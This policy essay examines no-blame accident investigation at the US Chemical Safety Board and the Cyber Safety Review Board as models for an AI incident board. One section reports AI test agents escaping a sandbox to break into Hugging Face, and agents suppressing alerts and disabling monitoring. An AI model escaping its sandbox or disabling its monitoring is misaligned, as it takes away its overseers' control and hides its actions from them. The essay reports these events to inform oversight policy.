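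The board also costs companies little. Taxpayers fund it, most plants will never have an accident that it investigates, and it cannot fine the few that do. Its reports can even help a company after an accident, because its findings are more credible than the company's own. Honeywell had three serious incidents at its plant in Geismar, Louisiana, including one in October 2021 that killed a worker. After the CSB published its report in May 2025, a Honeywell spokeswoman pointed out that the board had recommended no further improvements to the company's processes.

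This support had limits. The American Chemistry Council's statement backing the board also thanked the president for trying to use taxpayers' money wisely. The Chlorine Institute asked Congress to fund the CSB "or a comparable alternative," so it cared more about the investigations than about who did them. The industry's support probably also depends on the board's lack of enforcement power, since companies that welcome free accident reports might be less supportive if the board could shut down their plants.

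### What the board was doing in Longview

The board kept investigating while the administration tried to close it. The explosion at the Clairton coke works came ten weeks after the closure plan (Waldman and Northey, 2025, *White House plans to shut down board probing deadly steel mill blast*). The board approved its final report 357 days after the explosion. Under the president's plan, it would have spent most of that year shutting down.

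On May 26, 2026, a tank failed at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, releasing about 900,000 gallons of white liquor, a hot, highly caustic liquid used in making paper. Eleven employees died and three others were seriously injured. The CSB opened an investigation within a day, although it already had eight others in progress, including one into a fatal chemical leak at a pulp mill in Maine. The president's latest budget proposed no money for the agency after September, and the House was considering a cut to $8.2 million.

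Former board members and investigators warned that such a cut would damage the Longview investigation, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board Amid Longview Disaster*, a reprinted Seattle Times article. Catherine Sandoval, who had left the board the previous July, said the agency would probably have to reduce its staff. Johnnie Banks, a former investigator, said a major accident can require about 20 investigators and more than a year of work. Twenty people would be about half the agency's staff.

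Longview's representative in Congress, Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, happened to sit on the House Appropriations Committee. On June 3, eight days after the accident, the committee adopted her amendment restoring the full $14 million, according to her office's *Gluesenkamp Perez Secures Full Funding for Federal Agency Investigating Mill Incident* (2026). The amendment had support from both parties.

The Longview accident probably made the House agree sooner, but it may not change what the board finally receives. The House had also proposed $8.2 million the year before, and the Senate had restored most of the money without a disaster on this scale.

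The board published its first important findings on August 28. In July 2025, ten months before the failure, an inspection contractor had found that large parts of the tank's steel shell were thinner than the calculated safe minimum. The contractor called the tank "not fit for continued service" unless Nippon Dynawave repaired it, and warned of a high likelihood or consequence of failure. Inspections in October 2025 and February 2026 found the same problem. The company neither repaired the shell nor took the tank out of service, according to PaperAge's *CSB Says White Liquor Tank at Nippon Dynawave Mill Needed Repair* (2026), which reprints the board's announcement.

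These findings don't yet establish why the tank failed or why managers kept using it. If the board had closed, EPA and OSHA could still have looked for violations, but no other agency would clearly have been responsible for the wider investigation into how a company came to disregard three inspections.

### Empty seats

A president can also weaken the board by not nominating members. The CSB has not had all five members since 2011, according to AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026), and presidents of both parties have held office in that time. Since Sandoval left in July 2025, the only members have been Owens and Sylvia Johnson, both nominated by President Biden.

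The two-member board has a quorum, the minimum number of members needed to do business, although news reports have often said it lacks one. The normal quorum is three, but when fewer than three members are in office, the quorum is everyone who is left. Owens and Johnson can therefore approve reports, as they did for Clairton, but either of them can block any report, recommendation or change in a recommendation's status.

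A board with one member would be much worse off because it could not formally finish an investigation. The EPA Office of Inspector General, which also oversees the CSB, explained in its May 2026 report that a single member could approve the budget but not investigation reports or safety recommendations. The staff could still visit accident sites and test valves.

The Chemical Safety Board could lose one or both of its remaining members very soon. Johnson's five-year term began on February 3, 2022, so it ends in early February 2027. Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board's effectiveness* gives the same month for the end of Owens's term, which would leave the board empty. But the board's *Chairperson Steve Owens* states that he began a five-year term as chair on January 15, 2023, which would end in January 2028, and the inspector general expects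 Johnson's term to end first. If so, Owens will be the only member left unless the Senate confirms someone in the next two months.

The CSB has had empty seats before. Katherine Lemos, Trump's nominee for chair, was its only member from May 2020 until February 2022. She operated as a "quorum of one," and the agency completed three investigations in 2021. The inspector general had warned in 2020 that one person was unlikely to have all the necessary expertise or time. Under the present rules, a single member could not approve investigation reports. A board order revised in June 2026 also stops a lone member from changing the rules to gain more power (Chemical Safety Board, 2026).

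These limits have a sensible purpose, since Congress intended a board of experts and not one official with subpoena power, but they also make the agency easier to paralyze. A president who opposes the board could leave vacancies unfilled and wait for the remaining terms to expire, without needing Congress to act. If the courts allow presidents to fire members at will, firing one member of a two-member board would paralyze it immediately.

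### Quarrels, departures and the backlog

A board can fill its seats and still have members who work badly together. The board's worst management crisis came under President Obama, when nobody was trying to abolish it. Board member Beth Rosenberg left in May 2014, 16 months into a five-year term. Members of Congress from both parties accused the chair, Rafael Moure-Eraso, of mismanaging the agency, and investigators found that he had used private email for official business. In January 2015, Moure-Eraso and another member outvoted a third to give the chair more control. Moure-Eraso resigned that March.

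Three months later, the remaining members changed the voting rules. The board makes many decisions by written vote, but a member can ask to discuss an item in public first. Until then, the chair could delay that discussion because the chair controlled the agenda of public meetings. The new rule, the Chemical Safety Board's *Organization and Functions of the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board* (2015), requires the chair to put such items on a public agenda within 90 days and to hold at least four public meetings a year.

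The rule did not prevent another breakdown. Lemos resigned in July 2022, about five months after Johnson and Owens joined her. Critics had accused her of extravagant spending, and she wrote that disputes with her fellow members had made her less confident that the board could focus on its mission.

By then the agency had fallen far behind. It completed one investigation in 2020, three in 2021 and three more by early September 2022, while at least 17 were waiting, according to Insurance Journal (2022). At the 2021 rate, clearing those 17 would have taken almost six years, even with no new accidents. Several essential staff jobs had been vacant for more than a year. Lemos had hired seven investigators in a year, but new hires need time to learn the work, and their reports still needed a board vote.

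The Honeywell report came more than three and a half years after the worker's death, and the report on the Loy-Lange explosion in St. Louis had taken more than five years. In that time, another company could build and start up a similar plant without learning that it had the same defect.

Owens and Johnson promised to hire more people and simplified how the agency reviewed its reports. The CSB has improved a lot since then. In June 2026 it had nine open investigations, including Longview, and its recent reports have taken about a year. It achieved this with two or three members, so it apparently doesn't need a full board to work quickly. It does need enough investigators and members who agree with each other, which it has now but could lose.

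### What protected the board and what left it exposed

The board's most important protection was that Congress had created it by statute and funded it separately. The administration could propose closing it but needed Congress's consent. The Cyber Safety Review Board, by contrast, was set up under an executive order, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025 without a vote in Congress. An AI incident board set up by executive order could be shut down just as easily.

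The CSB also had defenders in many places. Chemical plants operate across the country, so an accident gives some member of Congress a strong reason to protect the investigator. Thousands of engineers can use a report about someone else's plant. An AI incident board might have fewer allies, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. It could gain more allies by publishing findings useful to the hospitals, banks and software companies that use those models.

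Relying on an annual budget made the board vulnerable. Congress could have funded it for several years at a time, which would have made it harder to threaten and easier to manage, but Congress is reluctant to give up its yearly control over funding. Industry fees are another option, but they would make an investigator financially dependent on the companies it investigates.

The appointment rules were the other major weakness, and simple changes to the law could fix part of it. The law could let members stay until their successors take office, as National Transportation Safety Board members may. It could also specify who approves reports when only one member remains, perhaps by letting that member act jointly with senior career investigators. The inspector general has warned about the CSB's shrinking board since 2020 but, like the CSB, can only make recommendations.

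## Does a promise not to assign blame bring out the truth?

A board with money and members still needs people to explain what happened, and after a fatal accident many of them have good reasons to say little. A company may be expecting lawsuits, and an operator may be afraid of losing his job or even of prosecution. Supporters of no-blame investigation argue that it makes these people more willing to talk. Their argument has four steps:

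1. People and companies hold back evidence that others could use against them.
2. An investigator who cannot punish anyone removes part of that fear.
3. The investigator therefore learns more about the causes of accidents.
4. Knowing more about the causes prevents more accidents.

It is easy to accept that people hold back evidence, given the chemical engineer Edward Speyer's experience that most companies keep accidents in-house.

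An investigator that can't impose penalties may not remove much of the fear of punishment, because other agencies still can, and the CSB cannot make promises on their behalf. Aviation offers more protection than the CSB can. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system for reporting safety problems, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Pilots send in many thousands of reports a year, which suggests that leniency works. But the waiver excludes crimes and accidents, so it wouldn't cover the kind of event that the CSB investigates.

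The CSB often learns more than a regulator would, though witnesses' candor may not be the main reason. Much of the best evidence from Texas City came from company records, which the board had the legal power to demand. Operators also explained why they routinely overfilled the tower. This is the kind of answer a no-blame investigator hopes for, but nobody knows whether the operators would have told OSHA the same thing. The CSB also asks broader questions than OSHA, so it could learn more even if witnesses were equally guarded with both.

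The available data are too limited to show whether the CSB's findings have prevented accidents, let alone whether its no-blame approach has.

### What the law protects

The CSB's statute bars the board's conclusions, findings and recommendations from any lawsuit for damages over the accident. A CSB regulation, *Testimony by Employees in Legal Proceedings* (eCFR, 2001), extends the ban to opinion testimony by the board's staff. Otherwise a plaintiff could get around it by calling the lead investigator as an expert witness.

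| Evidence | Can someone suing for damages use it? |
|---|---|
| The CSB's findings, conclusions and recommendations | No |
| An investigator's opinion about the cause | No, staff may not give it |
| What an investigator personally saw | Yes, if it is not reasonably available elsewhere, and only after the CSB has published its report |
| The company's own records and equipment | Yes, the CSB's rules do not protect them |
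| What a worker knows | Yes, a lawyer can question the worker directly |

Even when the regulation allows investigators to testify in a damages suit, they may do so only in writing or in a deposition (sworn testimony outside court), and only once per investigation. The CSB's general counsel must approve the testimony first.

The protection is weaker outside damages suits. The statute's ban does not mention criminal cases or penalties. In a criminal case, CSB staff may testify about facts if the general counsel agrees. The CSB prefers to publish its report before they testify, but the regulation allows for the fact that this may not be possible with a grand jury. The limits on testimony do not apply to federal administrative proceedings, which seem to include a company's challenge to an OSHA fine.

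None of these rules gives a witness immunity. If a worker tells the CSB that he skipped a safety check, OSHA can ask him about it the next day, and a plaintiff's lawyer can ask him about it under oath a month later. The regulation's stated purposes, according to the eCFR, are to save staff time, keep the board impartial and keep it out of controversies unrelated to its work. They do not include encouraging witnesses to speak. The rules mainly stop lawyers from using the CSB as a free source of expert testimony, and they do much less for the people it interviews.

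Other cases against a company also go ahead while the CSB is investigating. OSHA fined BP over Texas City long before the CSB finished its report. A company's lawyers therefore have to assume that anything they give the CSB may reach someone who can punish the company.

### Transocean refuses

On April 20, 2010, gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The CSB sent five subpoenas to Transocean, which owned the rig, seeking written answers to questions and records that included documents from Transocean's own internal investigation. The company did not fully comply, and the federal government went to court on the board's behalf.

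Transocean argued that the CSB had no authority to investigate the accident. The board's statute covers releases into the air from a "stationary source," and Transocean said the rig was a vessel, which could move. The statute also bars the board from investigating marine oil spills that the NTSB is authorized to investigate, and Macondo had caused an oil spill.

A federal appeals court rejected both arguments on September 18, 2014. Reavley (2014), in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, wrote for the majority that a vessel could also be a stationary source under this statute. The rig's thrusters were there to hold it in place, and it had stayed over the well for about two months, connected to the seabed by 5,000 feet of pipe. As for the oil spill, the CSB was investigating the gas release and explosion that came before it.

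The Fifth Circuit upheld the CSB's authority to investigate Deepwater Horizon by a 2–1 vote, according to Safety+Health's *CSB has authority to investigate Deepwater Horizon, court affirms*. The dissenting judge in *United States v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling Inc* thought the majority was helping the board expand into "novel territory disallowed by Congress." In about 20 years, the CSB had never before tried to investigate in connection with an offshore oil spill.

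| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2010 and 2011 | The CSB serves its subpoenas |
| March 2013 | A district judge orders Transocean to comply |
| July 2013 | The appeals court refuses to suspend that order during the appeal |
| September 2014 | The appeals court rules for the CSB |
| March 2015 | The full appeals court declines to rehear the case |

Transocean had resisted the CSB's subpoenas for nearly three years by July 2013, according to ISHN's *Transocean ordered to turn over subpoenaed documents to CSB* (2013). In *Statement from Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso*, Moure-Eraso (2014) gave the dates of the subpoenas and said the company had tried to delay the district judge's order as well as appeal it.

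Transocean's argument in the appeal was about jurisdiction, not fear of blame. But the company also faced many lawsuits over the accident, so it had an obvious interest in who read its internal investigation. The CSB's promise not to assign legal fault did not persuade it to hand the documents over. BP had at least as much to lose, yet it and other parties cooperated with the board, according to Moure-Eraso (2015), in *Statement by CSB Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso Regarding the Federal Appeals Court Action*.

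The subpoena power finally settled the dispute, but about four years passed between the first subpoenas and the appeals court's ruling. That would be too long for an investigator of AI incidents, because a developer might replace the model involved several times in that period. A statute for an AI board would also have to define terms such as "incident" and "developer" carefully, because a company under subpoena could challenge any ambiguous definition.

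### Who controls the site in West, Texas?

On April 17, 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in the town of West, Texas, set off an explosion of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. The CSB sent 18 investigators and other experts within 24 hours.

When investigators from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) arrived, the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) and the state fire marshal were already treating the site as a possible crime scene. A month later the CSB's chair, Rafael Moure-Eraso, wrote to Senator Barbara Boxer, who led the committee that oversaw the board, to complain and ask for help (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2013). He wanted access to evidence under ATF's control (Insurance Journal, *Safety Board*, 2013). He wrote that criminal investigators had kept exclusive control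 for a full month and "altered or removed almost all relevant physical evidence at the site" (Claims Journal, 2013). Boxer asked the agencies to respond quickly.

Two CSB investigators later described the dispute to the Center for Public Integrity. Johnnie Banks said ATF limited their access because it had not ruled out a crime, although there was no evidence of one. The limits made it harder to collect forensic evidence and interview eyewitnesses. Banks and his colleague Holmstrom concluded that the fire was accidental and suspected faulty wiring.

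ATF reached a different conclusion. In May 2016, four months after the CSB published its final report, ATF announced that somebody had set the fire deliberately. It said it had tested and eliminated "all viable accidental and natural fire scenarios" (Claims Journal's *Arson Blamed for Deadly Texas Fertilizer Plant Blast in 2013*, 2016). ATF did not identify a suspect and offered up to $50,000 for information leading to an arrest (Chemistry World's *Fire that caused West Fertilizer explosion was a 'criminal act'*). A year later it had arrested nobody (ISHN's *Four years later*, 2017).

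Jordan Barab, the former deputy head of OSHA, was leading its review of chemical safety policy when ATF announced its arson finding. He told Texas Public Radio (2021) that ATF had refused to brief OSHA or the White House on the finding and had still given them no real information about its basis. If the case rests on ruling out accidents, its strength depends on how complete ATF's list of possible accidents was and how well it tested each one. The explosion left a crater 93 feet wide, so little direct evidence for any explanation may have survived. It's reasonable to doubt the arson finding without being confident that the wiring was to blame.

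The CSB's main conclusions hold whether an arsonist or a bad wire started the fire. Its investigators were more interested in why the fire had killed 15 people than in how it started. The company kept tons of ammonium nitrate in wooden bins in a wooden building with no automatic sprinklers, and the law did not require them. Concrete storage or sprinklers might have prevented the explosion in either case.

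The arson finding still had consequences for safety policy, because an arrest seems a more natural response to a crime than new storage rules. Barab argues that the finding gave the first Trump administration a convenient excuse to roll back chemical safety rules written under President Obama. In that sense the search for a culprit interfered with prevention a second time, having already kept the CSB away from the evidence.

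An AI board would face a milder version of the problem at the site, because several agencies can each have a copy of the same logs, while a burned building can be dug up only once. Congress could require whichever agency gets the records first to preserve and share them. Access to employees would be harder to arrange, since a prosecutor may not want another agency to interview a witness first, and a lawyer may tell the witness not to speak to either.

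### Do wrongdoers escape?

Many people object that a no-blame inquiry lets the guilty off. Before the Longview tank failure, for example, the company had ignored three inspections, and relatives of the dead may reasonably want more than a list of recommendations.

The standard reply is that even when the CSB investigates, OSHA can still fine the company, prosecutors can bring charges and families can sue. After the explosion in West, the city fought a legal battle with two ammonium nitrate manufacturers for four and a half years, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Plaintiffs can also use the CSB's published report to learn which records to demand from the company.

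This reply works only if the other bodies have the power and the will to act. It also weakens the original argument that a no-blame approach makes witnesses feel safe. If OSHA, prosecutors and plaintiffs can reliably punish a company using the same facts, its employees still have plenty to fear from telling the CSB the truth.

Congress could offer witnesses clearer protection in exchange for candor. For example, it could bar prosecutors and employers from using what a person tells the investigator, but let them prove the same facts from logs and other witnesses. That would protect an engineer who admits a mistake but not a company whose records show that managers ignored a warning. It would also make some prosecutions harder, because a defendant could argue that the case grew out of the protected interview. The CSB's rules don't go this far, and they rely mainly on subpoenas to get information.

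### California sues OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, but the company disclosed it on July 21. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on November 16.

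In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames it on a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

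OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and pointed to its technical reports, the independent report it had allowed and its stronger safeguards. He also said the company would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

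The two sides disagree most sharply about openness. California says OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 cases in which the company lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. It also says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are allegations, and the gap between 80 and 27 could partly reflect different definitions of an incident.

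OpenAI had been much more forthcoming with other investigators. It invited staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to work at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe receiving more than a thousand unredacted records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators could not punish OpenAI or force it to hand anything over.

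If California's account is accurate, this contrast is good evidence that companies share more with people who cannot punish them. But OpenAI also had a say in what the outsiders studied. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes, which were the subjects California was asking about (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the report, although the investigators said that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

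The invitation affected the investigators too. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge being conscious that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced judgment calls about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims. Their admission illustrates a weakness of relying on invitations. The CSB doesn't need a company's goodwill to start its next case, because it can demand evidence without being invited.

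California has also used OpenAI's own safety publications against it. Boone notes that the lawsuit cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites a research report from a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A cautious lawyer at another AI company might now advise it to publish less. But California's central complaint is that OpenAI misled the public, so saying less is also legally risky.

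A no-blame board with the CSB's legal protections would not have prevented this lawsuit. California could still have demanded the same logs and quoted the same publications. The protections might not have kept the board's own report out of court either. The CSB's statute bars its conclusions from suits "for damages," but California is seeking penalties, repayment and court orders instead. Congress would need broader wording to cover a case like this.

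The board could have investigated the subjects that OpenAI kept out of the outside investigation and published its findings without OpenAI's approval. It could also have separated the question of why the safeguards failed from whether OpenAI broke the law. Both questions are now part of a lawsuit in which each side has reasons to release only what helps its case.

### Three researchers lose their jobs

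On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company did not give more specifics.

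The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts online. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

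These accounts don't establish who is right. An employee can be sincerely concerned about safety and still share something he shouldn't have, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more strictly against people who embarrass it. But whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from speaking up. The three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the case had already made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR lists the ability to interview staff among the things independent investigators need. Those interviews will be less useful if employees think a wrong answer could get them fired.

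A public board with subpoena power could have given Korbak a firmer legal position. METR was at OpenAI by invitation, so the company could decide what its employees could share. If the board had ordered him to answer questions, he would have had a legal duty to do so, and OpenAI could not have stopped him by citing its confidentiality policy alone. The order would also have recorded what the board asked for, making a later dispute about the limits of his job easier to settle.

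The no-blame rule would not have saved his job, because it restricts the investigator, not the employer. A separate part of the Clean Air Act protects chemical workers by forbidding employers to fire them for helping to carry out the law. An AI board would need a similar ban on retaliation, but the ban would probably cover only contact with the board. It would do little for Balesni's work with other companies, or for an employee who shared documents with a private evaluator on his own initiative.

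## What happened when the model was tried on computer security?

The US government has already tried using a no-blame board to investigate technology companies. In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds and used it to get into federal agencies' networks. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order directing the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to create a Cyber Safety Review Board, which would study major security failures and recommend improvements. Jeff Greene, who led the White House team that drafted the order, describes the board in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025) as loosely modeled on the NTSB.

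Outside experts were also working on adapting aviation's safety methods to computer security. *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, a brief from DFRLab at the Atlantic Council think tank, cites a November 2021 report on the subject by Robert Knake, Adam Shostack and Tarah Wheeler.

### Members with other jobs

DHS set up the cyber board in February 2022, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024). By early 2024 it had 15 members, all of whom had other jobs. About half were officials from bodies such as the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Department, and the rest came from outside government, including some from Google, Verizon and Palo Alto Networks. Trey Herr, who directs the Atlantic Council's cyber policy work, told the Senate in written testimony that the board had just five full-time staff (Herr, 2024, in *The Cyber Safety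 Review Board*).

The board could ask for documents and interviews but not demand them. It also had little independence from DHS. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that only the president, the secretary of homeland security or the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could assign it an incident. CISA is the part of DHS that helps protect federal networks, and its director passed the board's reports to the secretary. After a break-in at a federal agency, the board might have had to criticize CISA in a report that CISA's director would handle. Congress had made the NTSB independent to avoid this kind of conflict.

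### Log4j and Lapsus$

The board never investigated SolarWinds, although Biden's order had made that its first task. Its chair, Robert Silvers, a senior DHS official, said the White House and DHS had jointly decided that the board's time was better spent on a newer problem. DFRLab reports that commentators suspected other reasons, either that a review might embarrass the government or that the board might fail to get the evidence without subpoenas. Whatever the reason, the officials who decided what the board would investigate worked for the government whose security was in question.

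The newer problem was a flaw in Log4j, free software that programmers had built into a huge number of other programs. The board reported in July 2022 that it had found no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw before it became public. It recommended better ways of finding and fixing such flaws and more investment in open-source software. More than four months later, CISA disclosed that hackers had used the flaw inside a federal agency, so the board had finished its review before the incident was over. The government started new programs to support open-source software, but Herr thinks the Log4j and SolarWinds incidents may have prompted them more than the report did.

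The second review, published in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a criminal group that got into large companies mainly by tricking people. One trick such groups use is the SIM swap, in which a criminal persuades a phone company to move a victim's number to the criminal's phone, which then receives the victim's security codes. The board recommended tighter security at phone companies and login methods that resist this kind of deception.

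In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules against SIM swapping, and its chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, said the agency was doing exactly what the board had recommended. This is the best-documented case of a recipient following the board's advice, and the FCC had the power to bind the phone companies. But the FCC had opened its proceeding in 2021, before the board had any members, so the board probably added support for a rule the FCC was already working on.

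### The stolen key

The board's third review is the closest precedent for an AI incident board, because it examined how one powerful technology company failed. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into the email accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

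The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the hackers got in. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a kind of digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. The email service checks the signature before letting the person in. The hackers had one of these keys, which Microsoft had created in 2016, so they could forge tokens. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software meant that business and government accounts accepted it too. The hackers could therefore open essentially any mailbox on the service.

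The State Department noticed the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, because the department's security staff had written their own alert, known as "Big Yellow Taxi", for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium license. Most of the other victims had no such log, and Microsoft could not produce one afterward because it had never collected the data.

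A Microsoft key from 2016 still worked in 2023 because the company had stopped replacing the keys for personal accounts. It had been replacing them by hand, and stopped altogether after this caused a major outage in 2021. It had automated the process for business accounts but not for personal ones, and it had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old.

Nobody has established how the hackers got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer that could break its encryption. It suspected a link to a 2021 break-in, when the same group got in through the device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought, but it had no direct evidence of a link. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, Microsoft was still investigating and lacked the logs to settle the question.

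The board could therefore explain why a stolen key was so useful, but not how the hackers had stolen it, much as the CSB could explain why the fire in West, Texas, killed 15 people without knowing how it started. The board could still make many recommendations.

### What Microsoft's cooperation produced

Twenty organizations voluntarily gave the board evidence. Microsoft provided briefings and written answers, and the board thanked it for its "full cooperation."

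The board also asked Microsoft's competitors how they protected their systems. Google said it had redesigned its login system after a 2009 attack by hackers it links to the same group. Where possible, it now records each pass it issues in a database, which would expose a forged one. Amazon and Oracle described other protections. These answers gave the board a comparison that CSB investigations usually lack, and made it harder to argue that Microsoft's weaknesses were unavoidable. But the competitors were describing their own systems and had a commercial interest in looking better than Microsoft, which weakens the comparison.

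In a blog post on September 6, 2023, Microsoft wrote that the hackers had probably taken the key from a "crash dump," a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft soon realized it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key and told the board so in November, but it didn't correct the post. When the board asked about its plans, Microsoft replied that explaining its thinking would reveal confidential legal advice. It also told the board that the errors were "not material." After more questions, it published a correction on March 12, 2024, as the board was finishing its review.

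For six months, customers had believed that Microsoft had probably found the cause. The correction is good evidence that an official body can get results without a subpoena if it keeps asking questions. The delay also shows how long a cooperative company can take to correct a public mistake.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate." The first conclusion is well supported, because the 2016 key would have been useless by 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. The second is more of a judgment, based on a pattern of decisions, the comparison with competitors, the uncorrected blog post and a separate Russian intrusion that the board had not investigated. The pattern is persuasive, but the board did not have the years of internal budgets and audits that the CSB used to examine BP's management after Texas City.

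### Did Microsoft change?

DHS published the report on April 2, 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. That was less than ten months after the State Department discovered the intrusion, faster than the CSB usually completes a report.

The report contains 25 recommendations. The board asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with specific dates, and to consider putting security ahead of new features until security improved. It asked all cloud companies to replace keys automatically, provide basic security logs at no extra charge and promptly correct false statements. It also looked beyond the companies, as the CSB tries to do, and found that the government's security standards did not consistently require good handling of keys.

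Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded with a directive telling all employees to "Do Security" if they had to choose between it and another priority. Greene, who advised the board's chair during the review, credits the board with moving one of the world's most valuable companies to take "dramatic, public action." Another participant, the former NSA official Rob Joyce, wrote that he had seen Microsoft make a significant effort to improve its basic security (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

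Greene and Joyce both had a stake in the board's success, and some of the changes began before the board published its report. Microsoft announced its main security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, and had already stopped charging extra for some detailed logs. The intrusion, angry government customers and the prospect of a critical report could all have contributed to these changes. A directive also doesn't show what engineers did afterward. Better evidence would come from an annual check that the board also recommended, in which CISA would publish which protections the big cloud companies use and name any company that refused to answer.

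The wording of the cyber board's recommendations makes compliance hard to judge. The CSB gives each recommendation one recipient and a measurable action, but the cyber board addressed many of its requests to every cloud company at once, and one to cloud companies, phone makers and the government together. Herr urged Congress to require the board to track what happened to its recommendations, as the NTSB does. Nobody has published an adoption rate for the board's recommendations.

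### Could it rely on goodwill?

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs heard from critics of the board in January 2024, before the Microsoft report came out (*The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Wheeler, who runs a security company, complained that the first two reports amounted to telling people to install updates and use better login checks, which they already knew. She said that if the board had investigated a plane crash, it might have found that the pilot flew into the ground and advised pilots not to do it again. The Microsoft report is less open to this criticism because it traces the failure through a series of specific decisions.

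Wheeler also complained about the board's members, saying that an NTSB run the same way would have Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta executive investigating crashes. To guard against conflicts of interest, DHS lawyers reviewed members' finances for each case, and Heather Adkins of Google withdrew from the Microsoft review. Twelve members took part in that review, eight of them officials. But DHS had not published its criteria for deciding who had to withdraw, so outsiders could not check them.

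The conflicts of interest also made it harder to give the board more power. Wheeler wanted an independent board to have subpoena power, but said the existing one "absolutely should not," because members from industry could use it against competitors. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 large technology companies, made a similar argument and also feared that subpoenas would damage CISA's cooperative relationship with companies. Herr disagreed, arguing that a board could not take on the hardest cases if companies were free to refuse to cooperate.

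DHS had proposed a compromise in CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*. Only the board's federal members would vote on subpoenas, and two-thirds of them would have to agree. Courts and regulators could not use material against a company that had volunteered it, but the bill offered no such protection for subpoenaed material. The protection would give companies a strong reason to cooperate early, and it goes further than the CSB's rules. Regulators could still prove the same facts from other sources. Congress did not pass the bill.

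Critics also objected to the choice of cases. DFRLab wanted public criteria because the board chose cases in private. Several people questioned the Lapsus$ review, since companies and other agencies were already studying the group. Greene now agrees that it was a poor choice.

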